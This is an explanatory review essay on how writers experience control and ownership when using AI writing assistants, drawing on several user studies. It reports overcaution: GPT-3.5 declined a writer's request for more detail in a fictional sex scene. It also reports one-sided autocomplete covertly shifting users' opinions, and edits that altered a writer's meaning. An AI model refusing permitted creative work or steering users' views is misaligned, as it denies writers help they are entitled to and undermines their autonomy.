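Some of the writers wanted the AI to learn from their work and give them feedback instead of producing text. Baumler and colleagues suggest a similar tool that would point out traces of AI style left in an edited draft. They warn that such a tool could end up defining for people what it means to sound like themselves. This would be especially likely for a novelist trying out a new voice, since the tool would have learned only the old one.

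## Why do some writers feel they are fighting the tool?

A tool can match a writer's style and still produce a scene the writer doesn't want. Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues asked 17 students from American creative-writing master's programmes to write short stories with GPT-3.5 between February and July 2023 (*Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models*, 2023). One student described the experience as "fighting against the AI to produce what I wanted".

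The students wrote 30 stories, most of them 1,000 to 2,000 words long, and had three hours for each. They typed in a plot, GPT-3.5 wrote a first draft, and they could then edit the draft or ask for changes in a chat beside it. In half of the stories, less than 35% of the first draft remained in the final version.

Most of the students felt they had at least as much control as the AI. Most also found it somewhat helpful, though about a fifth found it hardly helpful. The student who felt they were fighting the AI was therefore not typical. But the study recruited people who were curious about AI, so a more sceptical group might have complained more.

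Writers who complain of fighting a tool may mean different things. The tool may break their concentration, take the plot in a direction they didn't intend, or change sentences they wanted to keep. It may also make a small correction so laborious that writing the scene themselves would have been quicker.

### Help that comes at the wrong moment

Proactive tools have to infer when a writer wants help, often from a pause in typing. A novelist who stops for 20 seconds might be stuck, or might be deciding whether a character already knows a secret.

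*AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that prepared suggestions when the writer hadn't typed for 20 seconds, but showed only a small dot until the writer chose to look. Eleven engineers each wrote one short story with this tool and another with an ordinary chatbot. One called the tool "meddlesome" when it acted on its own, but liked having ideas ready in the background. Another appreciated help with phrasing but felt that unrequested ideas about the story's theme invaded their territory. Some felt time pressure even from the dot.

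These irritations barely showed in the ratings. Participants felt better able to express themselves with the proactive tool, and Yoshida and colleagues detected no fall in sense of ownership and no rise in workload. But eleven participants are too few to rule out either effect, and most of them had little experience of writing fiction. Novelists might be more protective of their control over the text.

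Unwanted help may also cause little frustration if it is easy to ignore. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) let 16 employees of a software company decide in advance what kind of help they wanted and when. One participant set up a helper to suggest what a character might be thinking. Each suggestion appeared as a small tag that participants didn't have to dismiss. During a week of use, they often ignored the suggestions to keep their flow, yet their average satisfaction was 8.16 out of 10. However, all of them were regular AI users, and only eight of their 66 writing sessions were creative.

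### When the story goes somewhere else

Many of the students' complaints in 2023 were about what GPT-3.5 did to their plots. It kept adding happy endings and lessons. In one horror story, an alligator looked sad after attacking someone, as if it regretted the attack, and the writer had to ask for alligators that were "unreadable and neutral". Another writer rejected an ending in which four friends overcame their differences through art, and asked for something cynical. A third felt that the model had only one story and kept putting "a new skin" on it.

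The model also refused some requests. When a writer asked for more detail in a sex scene, it recommended leaving the draft as it was. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that the training meant to make models safe also made them less useful for dark or complicated fiction.

When the AI writes something unwanted, a writer can insist on changes or give in. One student often went along with the AI's narrative because it was "unpleasant to reinsert myself into the story and edit". This student found it more natural to prompt the AI again, and was among the few who felt that the AI had more control than they did. Frustration can be a sign that a writer is still trying to control the story. The student who complained of fighting kept rejecting unwanted versions, and may have ended up with more control as a result.

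The feeling of fighting the tool also depends on wanting something in particular. In The Yale Review's *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free*, Christopher Sorrentino describes using ChatGPT soon after its release to write, among other things, a Western about a town that makes explosive lingerie. The results were full of clichés and hackneyed plot turns, which he found part of their charm. He was avoiding another project, and a predictable plot twist didn't spoil anything he had planned.

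Some participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) also felt alienated and frustrated when writing arguments, apparently because the AI's stance or style differed from theirs.

### Rewrites that change too much

A writer may ask a tool only to polish a draft and get back something that no longer sounds like them. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) asked three leading models of the time to improve 300 short personal stories, and all three changed the writing in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31%, commas rose by 67%, and the share of stories containing a dash rose from 26% to 72%. The rewritten stories also used more phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back", and fewer words such as "because".

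One person wrote about a break-up in a long, breathless sentence that ended "but I'm absolutely broken". GPT-5.4 turned the ending into a separate sentence: "Even so, I am absolutely broken." The meaning is almost the same, but the new version sounds like someone who has had time to compose themselves.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the average size of their changes by only 32%. The instruction protected contractions fairly well but did little to prevent the loss of words such as "I" and "me". Van Nuenen suggests that such an instruction is better at stopping a model from adding things than from removing them. That would be a problem for writers, because an added flourish is easier to notice than a missing "I".

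These prompts asked for an improved or rewritten story, so some change was expected. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models narrower instructions for revising 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. Even when they asked for minimal edits or grammar corrections, the meaning shifted. One student had concluded that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". The grammar edit dropped "perhaps", added a condition about efficiency, and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits and the reason contradicted the conclusion.

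The models also received an expert's comments on each essay, some of which concerned its content, so the instructions may have conflicted. But Abdulhai and colleagues report that the comments helped limit the drift.

Losing their own voice does not always make writers unhappy with the result. In a separate experiment in the same paper, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini as they liked. Compared with people who wrote without AI, those who relied on it heavily said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied. They had chosen to rely on it and were writing a set essay for a paid study, so people who write to express themselves would probably mind more.

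### One wrong line, a whole new scene

A writer can usually fix a bad sentence in seconds, but a chatbot asked to fix it may rewrite the whole passage, and the writer then has to check that everything they liked is still there. The tool in the 2023 study let writers mark the passage they wanted to change, but one writer still complained that the AI "seems to default to redoing a text" instead of building on it.

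Another student's requests show how this can go on. The student first asked for an ending in which a character called Maggie became the chosen one. In the next request, the student explained that Maggie still had to die, as a sacrifice. In the third, the student objected that her superpowers were too much like *Carrie*, the Stephen King novel about a girl who moves things with her mind. Two of the three requests ended with "try again".

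An invented example shows when such repairs cost more than they save. Suppose a novelist could write the bicycle-shop scene by hand in 40 minutes. With a chatbot, each round takes three minutes to write the prompt, two to read the result and five to fix it:

minutes with the tool = rounds × (prompting + reading + fixing)

At ten minutes a round, the novelist saves time by finishing within three rounds, breaks even at four and loses time after that.

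The number of rounds depends on how particular the novelist is. Some mistakes are easy to patch, but others require a new draft. For example, if the chatbot has the older sister find the ledger instead of the younger one, the conversation that follows is wrong too. Suppose *k* decisions of this kind must be right, and the chatbot gets each one right with probability *p*. A draft is then usable with probability *p*^*k*, so the novelist needs 1 ÷ *p*^*k* rounds on average.

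| Decisions that must be right | Chance of getting each one right | Average rounds | Minutes with the tool | Minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 3.1 | 31 | 40 |
| 10 | 80% | 9.3 | 93 | 40 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.9 | 29 | 40 |

A novelist who cares about five decisions saves nine minutes with the less reliable chatbot, while one who cares about ten loses nearly an hour. This could help explain why two people using the same tool can disagree about whether it saves time.

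The example assumes the novelist learns nothing from a failed round. In practice, they would add "the younger sister finds it" to the next prompt and probably need fewer rounds. They could also state all ten decisions at the start, but that would make the prompt longer. They also may not know what they want until they see a version that gets it wrong.

Few figures exist for how long writers spend repairing AI text. Li and colleagues detected no time savings on stories drafted by ChatGPT, which suggests that prompting and fixing can use up much of the time a draft saves. Working with the tool can also be less satisfying. One of the 2023 students found that the AI's answers became more interesting the longer they worked with it, but thought this almost defeated the purpose, because it can be more satisfying for writers "to just do what they know they want to do".

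### Losing track of a long project

A novel gives a tool many more facts to get wrong. The model can use only what it learned in training and the text it receives with each request, and it can take in only a limited amount of text. In the 2023 tool, the story, the conversation and the model's reply had to fit into 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. When they no longer fitted, the tool discarded all but the last two exchanges of the conversation. A writer's request for unreadable alligators five requests earlier would be lost unless the draft already reflected it. One student had to split a 4,290-word horror mystery into three acts to get round the limit.

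Newer models can take in far more text, but writers still report the problem. flotisserie (2026), a blogger who works in mass communications, tried to write a story with Claude and found that it lost track of characters' details as the chat grew longer. The blogger concluded that the approach was unsustainable for narrative writing, where continuity matters.

A writer can also give the tool too little to go on. In *Part 4* of a series about editing the novel *Cobalt Lungs* with GPT, the novelist Bellec describes spending two weeks uploading only the manuscript. GPT's answers to questions about individual chapters were so useless that the experience "drove me a little crazy". Bellec then moved to a system of three documents, which may solve the problem but gives the novelist more to prepare before the tool is any help. Both accounts come from single users and may not be typical.

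Professional writers may give up on a tool even when they still feel the work is their own. *TombWriter* describes Grigis and De Angeli's seven-month study of professional playwrights. The playwrights maintained that the creative effort was theirs alone, but most eventually decided that the technology was unsuitable for writing plays. Measuring only ownership would have missed their dissatisfaction.

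### Would a better model end the problem?

Many of the complaints from 2023 were about bad writing, and AI prose has improved a great deal since then. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, 28 trained writers and AI models imitated well-known authors such as Marilynne Robinson in passages of 200 to 450 words, working from descriptions of the content. The writers then judged pairs of passages, never their own, without knowing which came from AI.

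When the models had only a prompt with samples of the author's work, the expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the authors' books, the experts preferred the AI passage in 62% of pairs. Current models may do even better.

The researchers later told 21 of the writers which passages had come from AI. One was "a little upset". Another, who had judged mainly by readability, worried about having chosen the easier passage over the more original one. A third went back to their own work and asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" Some responded that the value of writing lies in the process, which one called "a way of seeing or a way of thinking". The interviews may have made the AI look stronger than it was, because the researchers showed the writers only pairs in which the AI had won.

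The experiment shows that AI can write prose that experts admire, but not that it can write what a particular writer wants, because the researchers had already decided what each passage should contain and the judges compared only its quality and its likeness to the author's style. When writers use AI on their own books, the content is often the problem. For example, a model might write a beautiful paragraph in which the younger sister forgives her father, when the novel depends on her not forgiving him until the last chapter. The paragraph would be wrong for the book, and its quality would make it harder to delete. One of the 2023 students described a similar gap, saying that the AI had its strengths but its ideas "didn't speak to my life experience".

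Better models should still remove much of the frustration, because they can avoid clichés, keep track of longer stories and follow detailed instructions more reliably. In the repair example, raising the chance of getting each decision right from 80% to 90% cut the time by more than two-thirds. Models also differ in how much they flatten a writer's voice. GPT-5.4 changed the personal stories less than half as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, so the problem is not an unavoidable result of using a language model.

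Writers feel they are fighting the tool partly because it has to guess what they want but haven't told it, and this cause is the hardest to remove. A better model can make better guesses, but a novelist who hasn't decided whether a character's sister knows about his debts can't be sure that any guess is right. Some writers find wrong guesses useful. One student said that even disliking the AI's ideas "often gets ideas flowing". For a writer who has already decided, a wrong guess only means more text to fix.

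### Directing the tool or correcting it

Writers can work hard with a tool without feeling that they are fighting it. Joshi and Vogel's participants felt more ownership when they put more into the prompt. Participants in Lehmann and colleagues' study were less satisfied when they had to delete text the tool had added automatically than when they picked phrases. Together, these results suggest that effort spent directing a tool raises writers' sense of ownership, while having to correct it makes them less satisfied.

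This comparison is indirect. Joshi and Vogel's participants couldn't correct the story, while Lehmann's could tell the tool what to write only by typing part of the text themselves. The two experiments also used different models, tasks and questions. Lehmann's participants may have disliked GPT-2's writing rather than having to correct it.

Some evidence suggests that correcting AI output can be good for writers. *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that Wasi and colleagues found that people who actively edited AI suggestions or used them selectively felt more in control. In *I Wrote a Grimdark Novel With AI*, Cross treats correction as the real work of AI-assisted fiction. Without correction, the model repeats a few habits, such as making blood always taste of copper, and the novelist's job is to know what is wrong and fix it. A writer who sees correction this way may take pride in it.

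Directing the tool may also have a drawback. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that people who have worked on a prompt feel obliged to use the result, but can discard an unrequested suggestion without regret. They offer this as one explanation for why ownership did not fall with their proactive tool, but they did not test it. If they are right, a long prompt could make a story feel more like the writer's own but also make the writer more reluctant to reject a version that isn't what they wanted.

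A direct test would give two groups the same model and the same amount of time. One group would spend most of that time specifying the scene in advance, and the other would start from a short prompt and spend most of it correcting the draft. Participants would need to rate the finished scene separately from the experience of writing it, because a novelist might hate an hour of corrections and still like the scene.

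## Do writers who feel in control really steer the text?

Writers who feel in control throughout may still produce a different text from the one they would have written alone. Those who feel they are fighting a tool can at least tell that the story is going somewhere they didn't intend.

Suppose the writer of the bicycle-shop story pauses after the younger sister opens the ledger. A completion tool suggests that she recognises her sister's handwriting, and the writer rejects it. The tool then suggests that half the names belong to people who came to the funeral. The writer accepts this and writes a page about the neighbours' guilt. The writer was free to reject both suggestions and wrote nearly all of the page, but didn't choose which two ideas to consider. Without the tool, the writer might have thought of a third, such as that the father had quietly forgiven the debts.

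Writers who can reject any suggestion can keep any idea out of the text. But to decide what the text is about, they must also think of ideas, or at least look beyond the ones the tool offers. Their sense of control may depend mostly on being able to reject suggestions, while their actual control also depends on whether they come up with or look for other ideas.

### How suggestions change what people write about

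*Reactive Writers*, published in March 2026, gives the most detailed account of how this happens, though it studied opinion pieces, not fiction. Nineteen people from the United States and Britain wrote about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant based on GPT-3. Whenever they stopped typing for about two seconds, a suggestion appeared at the cursor. The researchers had set the assistant to praise social media for some participants and criticise it for others, which participants learned only afterwards. Right after writing, each participant watched a replay of the session with an interviewer, who paused it at key moments and asked what they had been thinking.

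The suggestions often arrived while people were still working out what to say. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant said. "I'm reading the sentence." People then tended to ask themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought about the subject. Some accepted anything that didn't contradict their argument, and one began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. Many later reworded the text or added examples from their own lives, but usually kept its point.

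Some participants changed their positions as a result. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions critical of it because they "weren't wrong". The finished piece covered fake news, mental health and harassment, none of which the participant had planned to discuss. Another said the suggestions had convinced them that social media had more drawbacks than benefits.

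The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment with a similar assistant, in which 462 people wrote without AI, 423 with a positive assistant and 406 with a critical one. A language model sorted the suggestions and the finished texts into 20 topics. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without AI, and people with the positive assistant wrote more about friends, family and global connections.

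Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about that topic by 3.97. If 10% of people would otherwise mention a topic, this would raise the figure to about 31%. The effect also appeared in the text people had written themselves, where the odds rose by a factor of 1.65, which would raise 10% to about 15%.

These two figures may exaggerate the assistant's influence, because it based its suggestions on what people had already typed. Someone who had started writing about addiction would probably have received more suggestions about it. The differences between the groups are better evidence, since people didn't choose which assistant they got. But the assistant was deliberately one-sided and interrupted often, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary tools may have weaker effects.

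Reading the suggestions also took up much of the time that using them might have saved. On average, people took about 31% of their text from the AI but finished only 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of a session that lasted just over four minutes.

### Why people felt in control anyway

Participants in *Reactive Writers* felt in control because they could reject or change anything. One denied having been influenced "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Another noticed drifting from a neutral position but was comfortable with it because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". A participant in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* felt "obviously still in control" of a piece after deleting a few sentences.

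Writers who felt in control were right that they could reject suggestions, but as *Reactive Writers* points out, "they could not choose which AI ideas they saw". Even the suggestions they rejected may have influenced them.

Three of the 19 participants found the assistant a constant intrusion. One of them, a trained writer, complained that the suggestions "almost never were taking my writing where I wanted to go". For instance, this writer wanted to begin with an overview, but the assistant went straight to examples. The writer tried to type fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing. Another participant thought the suggestions were unoriginal. The third disagreed with suggestions that favored social media and called them "rather annoying", but spent part of the piece arguing against them. This participant's opinion didn't change, but the assistant still affected which points the piece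 discussed.

A larger study suggests that autocomplete can change writers' opinions even when they don't use its suggestions. In two experiments for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write about social issues with one-sided autocomplete. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't realise it had influenced them. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Counting the AI's words in a finished text wouldn't detect this kind of influence.

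Fiction may be different, because a novelist isn't stating an opinion and may welcome an unexpected turn in the plot. Still, one participant in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* described a similar problem in creative work. Eight people at Google DeepMind made images, stories and videos with a tool that asked multiple-choice questions about their idea before generating anything. On average, they felt the tool slightly increased their control. But one participant, after choosing between options "at every step of the way", felt no ownership of the result and no longer knew "if this was what I wanted in the first place". Another found that such questions exposed things they hadn't thought through. Offering options can help people develop their ideas, but people can also choose from the options instead of forming an idea themselves.

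### What creative professionals told an AI interviewer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewed 1,250 professionals about AI, including 125 in creative work (Anthropic, 2025). Writers and authors made up 48% of the creative group, and visual artists 21%. All 125 said they wanted to stay in control of their creative output, but many described moments when AI had made creative decisions. One artist said the AI was "driving a good bit of the concepts" and put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". A musician admitted that a plugin "has most of the control when using this".

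These two people knew that they had given up some control, so their accounts show a gap between the control people want and the control they think they have, not between perceived and actual control. Others felt that they had kept control. A writer of gamebooks, in which readers choose what happens next, said there was "rarely a point" at which the AI seemed to drive the creative decisions.

Anthropic also compared what people said about their AI use with records of what Claude users do, but only for the general workforce, not the creative group. The company calls AI use "augmentation" when the person and the AI work on a task together, and "automation" when the AI does the task directly.

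| | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' descriptions of their AI use | 65% | 35% |
| Tasks in Claude conversations | 47% | 49% |

The first row counts people by the main way they said they used AI, while the second counts tasks in conversations, so the difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that people overestimate their own part in the work. Someone who spends an afternoon developing one story with Claude, then asks it to write three routine emails, could truthfully describe their main use as collaboration even though most of their tasks were automation. Anthropic lists other possible explanations, including that the interviewees and the Claude users were different people and that users may rewrite Claude's text after the conversation ends.

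The interviews also call for caution. Claude conducted them, in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, and helped analyse the answers. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in how people see AI, and it acknowledges that talking to an AI about AI may have affected what people said. Some participants might have been unusually polite about the technology, or keen to insist that they were in control. Anthropic published the transcripts, so other researchers can check its conclusions.

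Even an honest interviewee may not remember who contributed what. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each. They did each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say which ideas and sentences they had produced with the chatbot's help. They did worst when they had used AI for only one of the two steps. When people had used AI for the idea but written the sentence alone, their odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 95% lower than when they had done both alone. People also overestimated how accurate their memories were. A novelist who takes a plot idea from a chatbot and writes the scene alone may similarly misremember where the idea came from.

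### Were the professionals deceiving themselves?

Vintar, Brglez and colleagues in Slovenia read the 125 interviews with creative professionals and suspected that many interviewees had less control than they claimed. Some described handing AI a large part of the work, then said they were fully in charge. In *Who's driving?* (2026), the researchers call this a form of self-deception, driven by a desire to remain in control. They kept 120 of the interviews and tested the idea in three ways.

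They began by extracting short phrases, each made up of a subject, a verb and an object, and labelling common ones as human or AI agency. "I make decision" counted as human. "I use AI" counted as AI, because the AI carries out the work. They then calculated the AI's share for each part of the interviews:

AI share = AI phrases ÷ (AI phrases + human phrases)

The AI's share was high when people explained how AI fitted into their creative process, but much lower when they were asked who or what drove the creative decisions. Vintar and colleagues see this as a mismatch between what people do and what they believe about it. However, the two questions prompt different answers, as the table illustrates with an invented novelist who uses AI only to check spelling and dates.

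| Question | Novelist's answer | AI phrases | Human phrases | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does AI fit into your process? | "I use AI for spelling. I use AI for dates." | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Who drives the creative decisions? | "I have the ideas. I make the decisions." | 0 | 2 | 0% |

Both answers are true and the novelist isn't deceived about anything, yet the AI's share falls from 100% to zero. This method can't distinguish people who misjudge their role from those who describe it accurately.

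For the second method, the researchers used software to compare the meanings of a much larger set of phrases, and they found a similar pattern. This method has the same weakness, because it also compares answers to different questions. The researchers add that the software may treat "I use AI" much like "I use pencil".

The third method avoids this problem. Nine experienced creative professionals read the interviews without the answers about who was driving the decisions. They estimated how much the AI had contributed to the ideas and to authorship, on scales that appear to run from 0 to 100. The AI's share averaged 32 for ideas and 24 for authorship, so on average the judges agreed that the humans were mostly in charge. But a quarter of the interviews received an authorship score of at least 40 for the AI.

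None of the judges could see the finished works, and only one judge rated each field. The design judge always gave the AI zero for authorship because it can't legally be an author, so some differences between fields come from the rules each judge applied.

One case in the paper shows how hard these judgements are. A freelance photographer used AI in Photoshop to add red tape and an embroidered heart to a picture of a dress, as a client had asked. The judge gave the AI 90 for both ideas and authorship, but the photographer claimed to drive the creative decisions "most of the time". The AI had produced the new parts of the image, but the client had specified them, and the photographer had adjusted the prompts until the picture matched the real dress. The photographer and the judge may have meant different things by "creative decisions".

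"Self-deception" is too strong a word for what the evidence shows. Researchers would need to show that people's beliefs about their control are false, and that a wish to be in control keeps them from seeing it. The interviews contain no independent record of who decided what, and the study didn't measure motives. People can also overestimate their share of joint work simply because they remember their own contributions more easily, as the paper mentions. Vintar and colleagues fairly conclude that their results "weakly support" the idea that professionals underestimate the AI's contribution.

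### Does understanding the tool help writers oversee it?

If writers overlook a tool's influence, explaining how the tool works might help. *From Use to Oversight*, published in April 2026, tested this with 48 people writing cover letters. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use an AI writing assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant generated suggestions. When participants pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five suggestions. The researchers had deliberately put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five.

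The longer explanation seemed to make people less careful, although the researchers had expected the opposite. People who had seen it accepted about 11 faulty suggestions per 1,000 words, compared with 6 in the other group, and their finished letters contained more errors. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for, accepted or edited suggestions overall. They also felt about equally in control, and both rated their ownership at about 3.9 out of 5.

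In interviews, participants said they felt in control because they could ask for suggestions when they wanted them, reject them and edit the text. All participants had these options, which may explain why perceived control didn't differ between groups even though one group left more mistakes in. Everyone noticed that some suggestions contained errors, but knowing that mistakes are likely and being able to remove them evidently doesn't guarantee that people will do so.

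The researchers suggest that the explanation made people trust the assistant too much, but there are other possible reasons. The nine-minute video may have left people more tired, and only 42% of those who saw it were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. After the researchers accounted for native language, the difference in accepted faulty suggestions was no longer statistically significant. In an earlier pilot with eight people, by contrast, the group with the longer explanation accepted a smaller share of faulty suggestions. The experiment gives little reason to think that explaining the technology makes writers more careful, though it doesn't establish that it makes them careless.

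It also tested only surface errors, which don't show whether a text matches its writer's intent. A cover letter can contain two spelling mistakes and still say what its writer meant, while a novelist might correct every comma in a suggested scene without noticing that the scene has changed which character the story is about.

### Isn't taking a good idea just part of writing?

Writers have always taken ideas from editors, friends, newspapers and overheard conversations. A novelist who uses an editor's suggestion for an ending still controls the book, even if they would never have thought of the ending themselves. On this view, the writer of the bicycle-shop story found an idea about the funeral guests, recognised its value and developed it. The professional writers Hwang and colleagues interviewed mostly took a similar view, judging contribution by who decides what goes into a text.

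Some evidence supports this reply. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political issues. For each paragraph, an AI wrote a second version from the person's paragraph, notes or numerical rating of their opinion. People could edit the AI's version until it reflected their views, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better. They had already written their own version, so they weren't choosing the AI's just to save effort.

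However, other readers thought the AI versions made the writers seem more extreme and more confident, and most writers said they didn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 people, Röttger and colleagues warned some participants about such changes. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it. The researchers conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain the preference, and that people may accept the distortion in return for clearer writing. But a general warning doesn't show people what has changed in their own paragraph, so someone can believe that AI often exaggerates and still miss an exaggeration there.

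An editor also usually gives advice after reading a draft, when the writer has had a chance to work out what the book is about. An autocomplete tool can interrupt before then, and does so many times an hour. The writer then has less to compare the tool's ideas with, though the timing doesn't make the ideas any worse.

### Telling influence from loss of control

Researchers can show that AI suggestions influence a text by showing that the suggestions change it. To show that the writer has lost control, they would also need to know what the writer wanted and whether the writer would still accept the change after seeing the alternatives.

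In an experiment, researchers could first ask novelists to write down what must happen in a scene and what they haven't decided. For the bicycle-shop story, one novelist might insist that the sisters stay on bad terms but be undecided about the ledger. Half of the novelists would then get suggestions that lead towards burning the ledger, and the other half towards collecting the debts. A week later, all of them would see both sets of suggestions and could revise their scenes.

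| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The endings don't depend on which suggestions people got | The tool had little influence on the ending |
| The endings follow the suggestions, and people keep them after seeing the alternatives | The tool influenced the authors in a way they accept |
| The endings follow the suggestions, but many people change them after seeing the alternatives | The authors had less control over the first draft than they could have had |
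| People drop something they had said must happen, then put it back a week later | The authors lost control of something they cared about |

The second result would be the hardest to interpret. Writers might keep an ending because they have grown attached to it, or because the suggestions changed their taste, much as autocomplete changed people's opinions in experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Giving a third group the same suggestions from a human editor would show whether the effect is specific to AI or happens with any advice. Some writers will change their minds for good reasons while writing, so researchers would need to ask them why they dropped part of their plan.

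Researchers could test more directly whether writers can steer the text by giving them all a fixed goal, such as ending the scene without a reconciliation, while the tool keeps suggesting that the characters reconcile. Independent readers would judge whether each writer had met the goal. If the writers also rated how much control they had felt, researchers could see whether those who missed the goal still felt in control.

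## What do practising writers hand over, and what do they keep?

In most of the experiments on control and ownership, paid participants wrote a few hundred words on a set subject. People who write by choice or for a living may spend years on one book, and many can refuse to use AI tools. Their reasons for writing also vary. A playwright who loves working out dialogue loses something by delegating it, while an author who has to publish every month may be glad to hand it over.

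The fullest recent study of such writers is *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026), about a Google DeepMind app of the same name that plans and drafts stories. The researchers consulted 42 experts while developing the app. Eighteen gave one-hour interviews about the design and 25 took part in three-hour writing sessions, with one person doing both. Most worked in theatre, film or television, as playwrights, screenwriters, producers or teachers. The list of participants includes a poet and two comedians but no novelist.

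### A tool that plans from the top down

Fabula works on a story at three levels. It first turns the writer's idea into a story plan, which sets out the characters, what each of them is hiding, and a list of scenes. For each scene, the plan covers what happens, where and when, and what the audience learns and feels. Fabula then divides each scene into beats, which are stretches of usually no more than ten lines in which something significant changes. It writes the script only after that.

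For the bicycle-shop story, the plan might have the audience learn in scene two that the father never collected his debts. The beats could then have the younger sister find the ledger, the older one tell her to throw it away, and a customer walk in. The writer can edit any level. Changes to the plan carry down into the script, and the plan is updated when a change to the script contradicts it, unless the writer switches this off.

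The app has two views, named after a distinction that the novelist George R. R. Martin popularised. Architects plan the whole story before they start, and gardeners discover it as they write. The Architect view shows the plan beside the script. The Gardener view hides the plan and lets the writer work one beat at a time.

Even writers who liked planning found the plan too rigid. One didn't know at the start how many scenes a story would have. Another couldn't add a character "without messing up the rest of the plot". A third repeatedly changed scene three so that a character ended up locked away, but the change didn't carry through to scene six, where the character was still free. Mirowski and colleagues conclude that the coherence they had deliberately built into the tool reduced the writers' agency. They later added a way to lock parts of the plan.

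### Which of the developers' fears came true?

The developers expected that writers might see the script as the AI's work, lose creative decisions to the tool, and worry about losing their skills. Mirowski and colleagues report that the study confirmed these concerns, but the evidence for each is different.

The evidence is strongest for the loss of control, because writers experienced it while using the app. Their ratings of ownership, pride and satisfaction were mixed. Two writers felt some ownership or agency because they had edited extensively, while three others pointed out that the AI had produced most of the text. Another found most of the output inspiring, but thought this was "because I top-loaded it so much" with their own material. These comments fit the experiments, in which people felt more ownership when they wrote a larger share of the text or put more into the prompt.

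The same writer said that if a thousand people gave the tool similar prompts, they might all receive much the same story, and asked, "is that my story?" The experiments had not covered this problem. Someone could work hard on a text, control it closely and still feel less ownership of it because it might not be unique.

Writers in the study worried that Fabula might erode skills, but nobody used it for long enough in the sessions to show whether it does. One said that with some writing skills "you only get better by doing it", and another was glad that such tools hadn't existed when they were a child. Several participants who teach drama nevertheless saw a use for Fabula in the classroom.

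These were experienced writers, but they were doing a short paid task. In each session, they had 90 minutes to watch a presentation of the app and use it, and its developers then led a discussion. The developers invited criticism and received plenty. But a writer who enjoys a tool for an hour may abandon it later, as most of the playwrights in Grigis and De Angeli's seven-month study did.

### Ideas from the tool, dialogue from the writer

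The writers mostly wanted to use Fabula early in a project, to build a story world, try out directions or get past a bad first draft. One would use it "at the very beginning" and never in production. A television screenwriter would move the first draft to an ordinary script editor and rewrite the dialogue there. An executive producer who also writes screenplays called dialogue "the easiest part of the equation" and thought pasting in the AI's version unchanged was the most pessimistic way to use the technology.

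Some writers wanted the tool to read their work instead of writing it. One said "the most helpful output was the analysis of what I wrote". In response, the developers added a chat panel that comments on a writer's script.

Others doubted that they needed help getting started. A television producer recommended going for a walk without a phone. A playwright and director said that reviewing Fabula's versions took longer than writing a scene from scratch, because the app produced so much "amateur-level material". For this writer, using the tool only for ideas would not save time either.

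Mirowski and colleagues also calculated a Creativity Support Index, a score based on questions such as whether the tool let people explore ideas and whether the results were worth the effort. Scores were highest among novices and people who had worked in film, and lowest among theatre makers. This makes sense because Fabula's scripts tended to read like screenplays even when writers asked for a stage play. One playwright objected to planning what the audience should feel, since some contemporary theatre aims to leave a play open to many interpretations. But with only 25 participants, the groups for each field were very small, so a few individuals could account for the differences.

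### What writers expected before they had such tools

An earlier study, *Holding the Line* (Behrooz, Tian and colleagues, 2024), found that writers' openness to AI depends on the task and on why they are writing. The researchers interviewed 37 American writers aged 23 to 70, from hobbyists to professionals. Each writer tried ChatGPT on a storytelling task and then looked at sketches of other ways AI might help.

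The researchers describe three modes of writing. In "hedonic" mode, people write for fun or to learn. In "scribe" mode, they write to meet a goal, often on a deadline and usually for money. In "artiste" mode, they care most about self-expression and craft. The mode often depends more on the project than on the person, so a screenwriter could be a scribe at work and an artiste on an unfinished novel. The table shows how open writers were to AI in each mode.

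| Stage | Hedonic | Scribe | Artiste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding ideas | Open | Open | Partly open |
| Drafting | Open | Partly open | Reluctant |
| Keeping track of the story | Open | Open | Open |
| Getting feedback | Open | Open | Open |
| Revising | Open | Partly open | Reluctant |

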